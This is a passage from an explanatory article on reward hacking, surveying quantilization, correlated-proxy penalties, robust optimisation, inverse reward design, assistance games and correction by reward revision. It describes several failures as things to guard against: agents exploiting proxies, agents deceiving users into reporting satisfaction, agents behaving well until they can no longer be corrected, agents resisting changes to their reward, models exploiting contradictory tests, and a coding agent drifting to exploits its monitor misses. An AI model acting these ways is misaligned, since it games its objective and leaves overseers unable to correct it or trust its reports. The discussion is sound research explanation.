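*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines cases where the proxy can miss benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the engineers' changes do $100 of unrecorded good and the other half do $100 of unrecorded damage. Their average harm is zero, but a quantilizer with a q of 0.5 might pick only from the damaging half. Carey proves that if an action's unrecorded good and harm are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. If only the harm is limited, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantilizer in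 between.

Carey tested the method in three small environments, using recordings of people playing. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In Mountain Car, a car should reach a finish line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

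Agents that maximised the proxy exploited it in all three environments, and both the quantilizers and pure imitation did better. In Hopper, a quantilizer with a q of 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but in the other two environments the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only in Pinball. The quantilizers also only approximated the theoretical method, because they were neural networks trained on a limited set of recordings. For example, the top 1% of the 3,835 Hopper recordings is about 38 recordings.

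*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to an agent that observes a false reward in some states. In the simplest case, the agent can stay in any state, and rewards run from 0 to 1. It picks at random among all the states whose observed reward reaches some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, at least 10% of states reach it, and 1% of all states have a false observed reward. At most a tenth of the candidates are then false, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. An agent that maximised observed reward might settle in a false state and get a true reward of zero. The method relies on good states being plentiful, so it would be far less useful for a task that few states satisfy.

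### Staying where the proxy worked

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also compare a system with a base policy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want in the behaviour they have in mind. When people drive normally, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter trips. Their definition has two parts:

- A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits.
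- Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

This definition is more forgiving than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order. It also excludes rewards that were unrelated to the goal from the start. A mediocre result counts as reward hacking only if it is worse than the base policy's.

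The definition suggests a remedy, which is to penalise a policy for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy. Let G be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that its gain in true reward, measured the same way, is at least

(G − √((1 − r²) χ²)) / r

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. For each state-action pair, it takes the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the old policy's and subtracts 1, then averages the results over the new policy's visits. With a correlation of 0.8, a G of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If the policy moves further from the old one to reach a G of 1, and χ² rises to 4, the lower limit falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out reward hacking.

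The chi-squared divergence is much more sensitive to rare events than KL divergence. If a policy raises the frequency of one situation from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is about 0.08, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far two policies diverge in the states they reach as well as in the actions they choose. In the diabetes simulation, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each decision, so that each action looks almost identical, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visited states detects the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement in general.

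They tested the method in five environments. Three came from Pan and colleagues, but in the diabetes simulation Laidlaw and colleagues made health the true reward and cost the proxy, the reverse of the original arrangement. The fourth was a chatbot with a large reward model as the true objective and a small one as the proxy. In the fifth, a small grid, a robot waters tomatoes but can also stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. These are the true rewards, where higher is better:

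| | Base policy | Proxy with no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
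| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the chatbot, a penalty on actions and a penalty on states are equivalent, because each reply ends the task. The two penalties would differ for an agent that uses tools over many steps.

How much improvement a policy gives up by staying near the base policy depends on the environment. In the traffic and diabetes environments, training with the χ² penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward would have brought, but in the epidemic environment it achieved only 11%. The researchers also chose the strength of each penalty by checking which gave the highest true reward, and a designer who can't observe the true reward can't do that.

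### Preparing for the worst reward that fits

A designer who knows only the correlation between the proxy and the true reward can't tell which of many possible reward functions is the true one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. They find a formula for that worst case, so training doesn't have to search for it. Relative to the reference policy (their name for the base policy), the gain in true reward is at least

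r G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a G of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.46 instead of 0.38.

Liu and colleagues compared their policy with the one trained by Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Here the reference policy scores 0, and one unit is a standard deviation of its reward:

| | True reward, Laidlaw and colleagues | True reward, Liu and colleagues | Worst case, Laidlaw and colleagues | Worst case, Liu and colleagues |
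|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Epidemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Diabetes | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Chatbot | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

The robust policy has a better worst case in all five environments but a lower true reward in three. Its worst case is negative in all five, so it could still perform worse than the reference policy under a true reward that fits the correlation. These worst cases exclude situations that the reference policy never visits. The correlation gives no information about those situations, so nothing limits how bad they could be.

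The method also needs a value for r, which can't be measured without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. In the tomato grid, the reference policy has a true reward of about 6 on the original scale. The robust policy earned 8.2 when trained with r = 0.4, but only 0.1 with r = 0.1 and 0.4 with r = 0.9. If r is too low, the policy is trained to guard against absurd rewards, and if r is too high, it relies too heavily on the proxy.

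A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with unknown weights. The designer can then use the worst-case weights to see where her proxy is most vulnerable. In the epidemic, this version achieved a true reward of 3.7, the best of any method. Its worst case under weighted sums was 0.65 when the designer's list of features was complete, but −0.17 when the true reward also included political cost, which the proxy had left out. The method therefore copes better when the designer misjudges how much a feature matters than when she leaves it out.

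### Treating the objective as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and other researchers proposed in 2017, has the agent itself doubt the reward function. The agent treats it as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environment where she tested it. The method assumes that she was likely to choose a proxy that worked well there:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the test environment, and β represents how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

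Suppose a designer tests a robot on grass and paths, and the robot later encounters lava. If grass were truly terrible, her proxy reward would have produced bad behaviour in the tests and she would probably have changed it, so the robot can trust the proxy about grass. But the tests didn't include lava, so her choice of proxy is equally consistent with a true reward that ignores lava and one that penalises it heavily. The robot therefore remains as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

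Suppose that crossing the lava saves 5 points, but the robot assigns a 10% chance to losing 100 points by crossing. Crossing is then worth 5 − 10 = −5 points on average, so the robot goes around. If it assigns only a 1% chance to that loss, crossing is worth 5 − 1 = 4 points, so it crosses. A robot that plans for the worst case would go around either way, but it would also avoid a new road that was safe.

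The original experiments used small grid worlds with a few kinds of terrain. In a richer environment, the agent has to recognise when something is new in a way that matters. It also has to consider the other proxies the designer might have written, which soon takes a lot of computation. If the shop tested its website agent on a network where nobody could edit the monitor, the agent would infer that the tests gave no evidence about whether editing it was acceptable, but it would still need a plausible prior to conclude that the shop would object.

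### Learning from the person during the task

An assistance game keeps the person involved after deployment. The person and the agent share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the agent has to learn it from what she does. Liu and colleagues note that this removes the agent's incentive to deceive her, because its performance depends on her actual reward rather than on a score.

An agent in this position often has good reason to ask before it acts. Suppose the shop's agent thinks an update has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the shop and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Installing it is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking an engineer who knows the answer is worth 6 on average, because she will approve the update only if it is good.

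The value of asking shrinks towards zero as the agent becomes more confident. If it thinks the update has a 99.9% chance of being good, installing it straight away is worth 9.97 and asking first is worth 9.99. If the time lost by asking reduces that second value by 0.1, the agent won't ask. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified, but that confidence depends on its model of people, which may be wrong.

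Suppose an assistant is trying to learn whether a customer prefers cheap products or fast ones. It assumes that people choose what they prefer 90% of the time. In fact, this customer is in a hurry and buys whatever comes first on the page, and the shop lists cheap products first. Each purchase multiplies the assistant's odds that she prefers cheap products by 9. After five purchases, those odds have grown about 59,000-fold, and further purchases will make the assistant more confident in its mistake.

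A richer model of people could allow for haste, forgetfulness and social pressure. But different combinations of preferences and mistakes can explain the same choices, so more data alone won't always identify the right one. An assistance game therefore replaces the problem of writing a correct reward with the problem of writing a model of people that includes the truth as a possibility. Laidlaw and other researchers have trained an assistant this way to help people build in the game Minecraft, and it reduced the number of actions they had to take. Minecraft players usually have a clear idea of what they are building, and a mistaken block is easy to remove.

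### Changing the reward as people complain

In 2025 the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that future agents should learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards built from signals in the environment. If a user asks an agent to improve her fitness, a neural network might combine her heart rate, hours of sleep and step count into a reward, and her feedback would adjust the network. If she said that the agent was making her walk so much that she was exhausted, the network would give more weight to sleep.

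Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward in this way before it did serious damage. For example, an agent that maximised paperclip production would get a new reward once people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people set goals for one another and change them when someone games the system. They accept that the approach doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

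Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result on frequent updates gives some support to Silver and Sutton's proposal, but only if people can see what has changed and can still alter the objective. Silver and Sutton present it as a research direction and do not test it.

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning may become much more central to AI, but he rejects this plan for making it safe. One of his objections is that if the reward network learns to satisfy the user, the agent can do well by deceiving or pressuring her into saying she is satisfied.

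He also doubts that people can keep correcting the reward. Developers usually run an agent, notice what it does wrong, change the reward or the environment, and try again. This works as long as they can see the failure and undo it. But an agent that understands this process can predict that people will correct any misbehaviour they see, so it may behave well until they can no longer correct it. It might also try to stop people from changing its reward, since a different reward would lead it to do less of what it now pursues.

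Byrnes thinks an unfamiliar situation isn't always dangerous, because an agent that keeps learning soon gathers experience of whatever is new. The exceptions he names are irreversible actions, which the agent can't learn from in time, and situations it deliberately avoids. He also thought in 2025 that developers could train language models out of flagrant lying and cheating, because both are easy to see. Cheating, at least, has proved harder to remove than he expected. Zhong and colleagues later found that GPT-5 exploited contradictory tests about as often as the older o3.

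His strongest objections apply to systems that can plan around their own correction. The shop's assistant only talks to customers and is easy to switch off, and a user who is tired of walking can tell her fitness agent so. Revision is a reasonable safeguard in these cases. It is less reliable when an agent controls the channel people use to complain, because the objective can then stay wrong without anyone finding out.

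### When correction hides the problem

Correction can fail even if the system never plans to avoid it. Suppose the shop's coding agent solves problems honestly in 90% of its attempts, uses an exploit that the shop can detect in 9%, and uses one that the shop can't detect in 1%. An honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and both exploits earn 1. The shop notices the first exploit and reduces its reward to 0. If training multiplies each probability by e^(k × reward) and rescales the results, as in the railway example, the agent changes as follows:

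| | Before training | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempts | 90% | 62% | 3% |
| Exploit the shop detects | 9% | 0.02% | Almost 0 |
| Exploit the shop misses | 1% | 38% | 97% |

From the shop's records, the correction appears to have worked, because the exploit the shop knows about has nearly vanished. But the total rate of exploitation has risen from 10% to 97%. This can happen even if the agent has no representation of the shop's monitoring, since training reinforces whatever still earns a high reward.

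The correction would have worked if the shop could have detected both exploits, or if honest attempts had earned as much as the exploit it missed. Checking a random sample of attempts by a different method could reveal the problem, provided the shop doesn't also train on the results. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports early success with a method that leaves the reward unchanged, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. The method uses an imperfect monitor to confine unwanted behaviour to parts of the network that can be removed.
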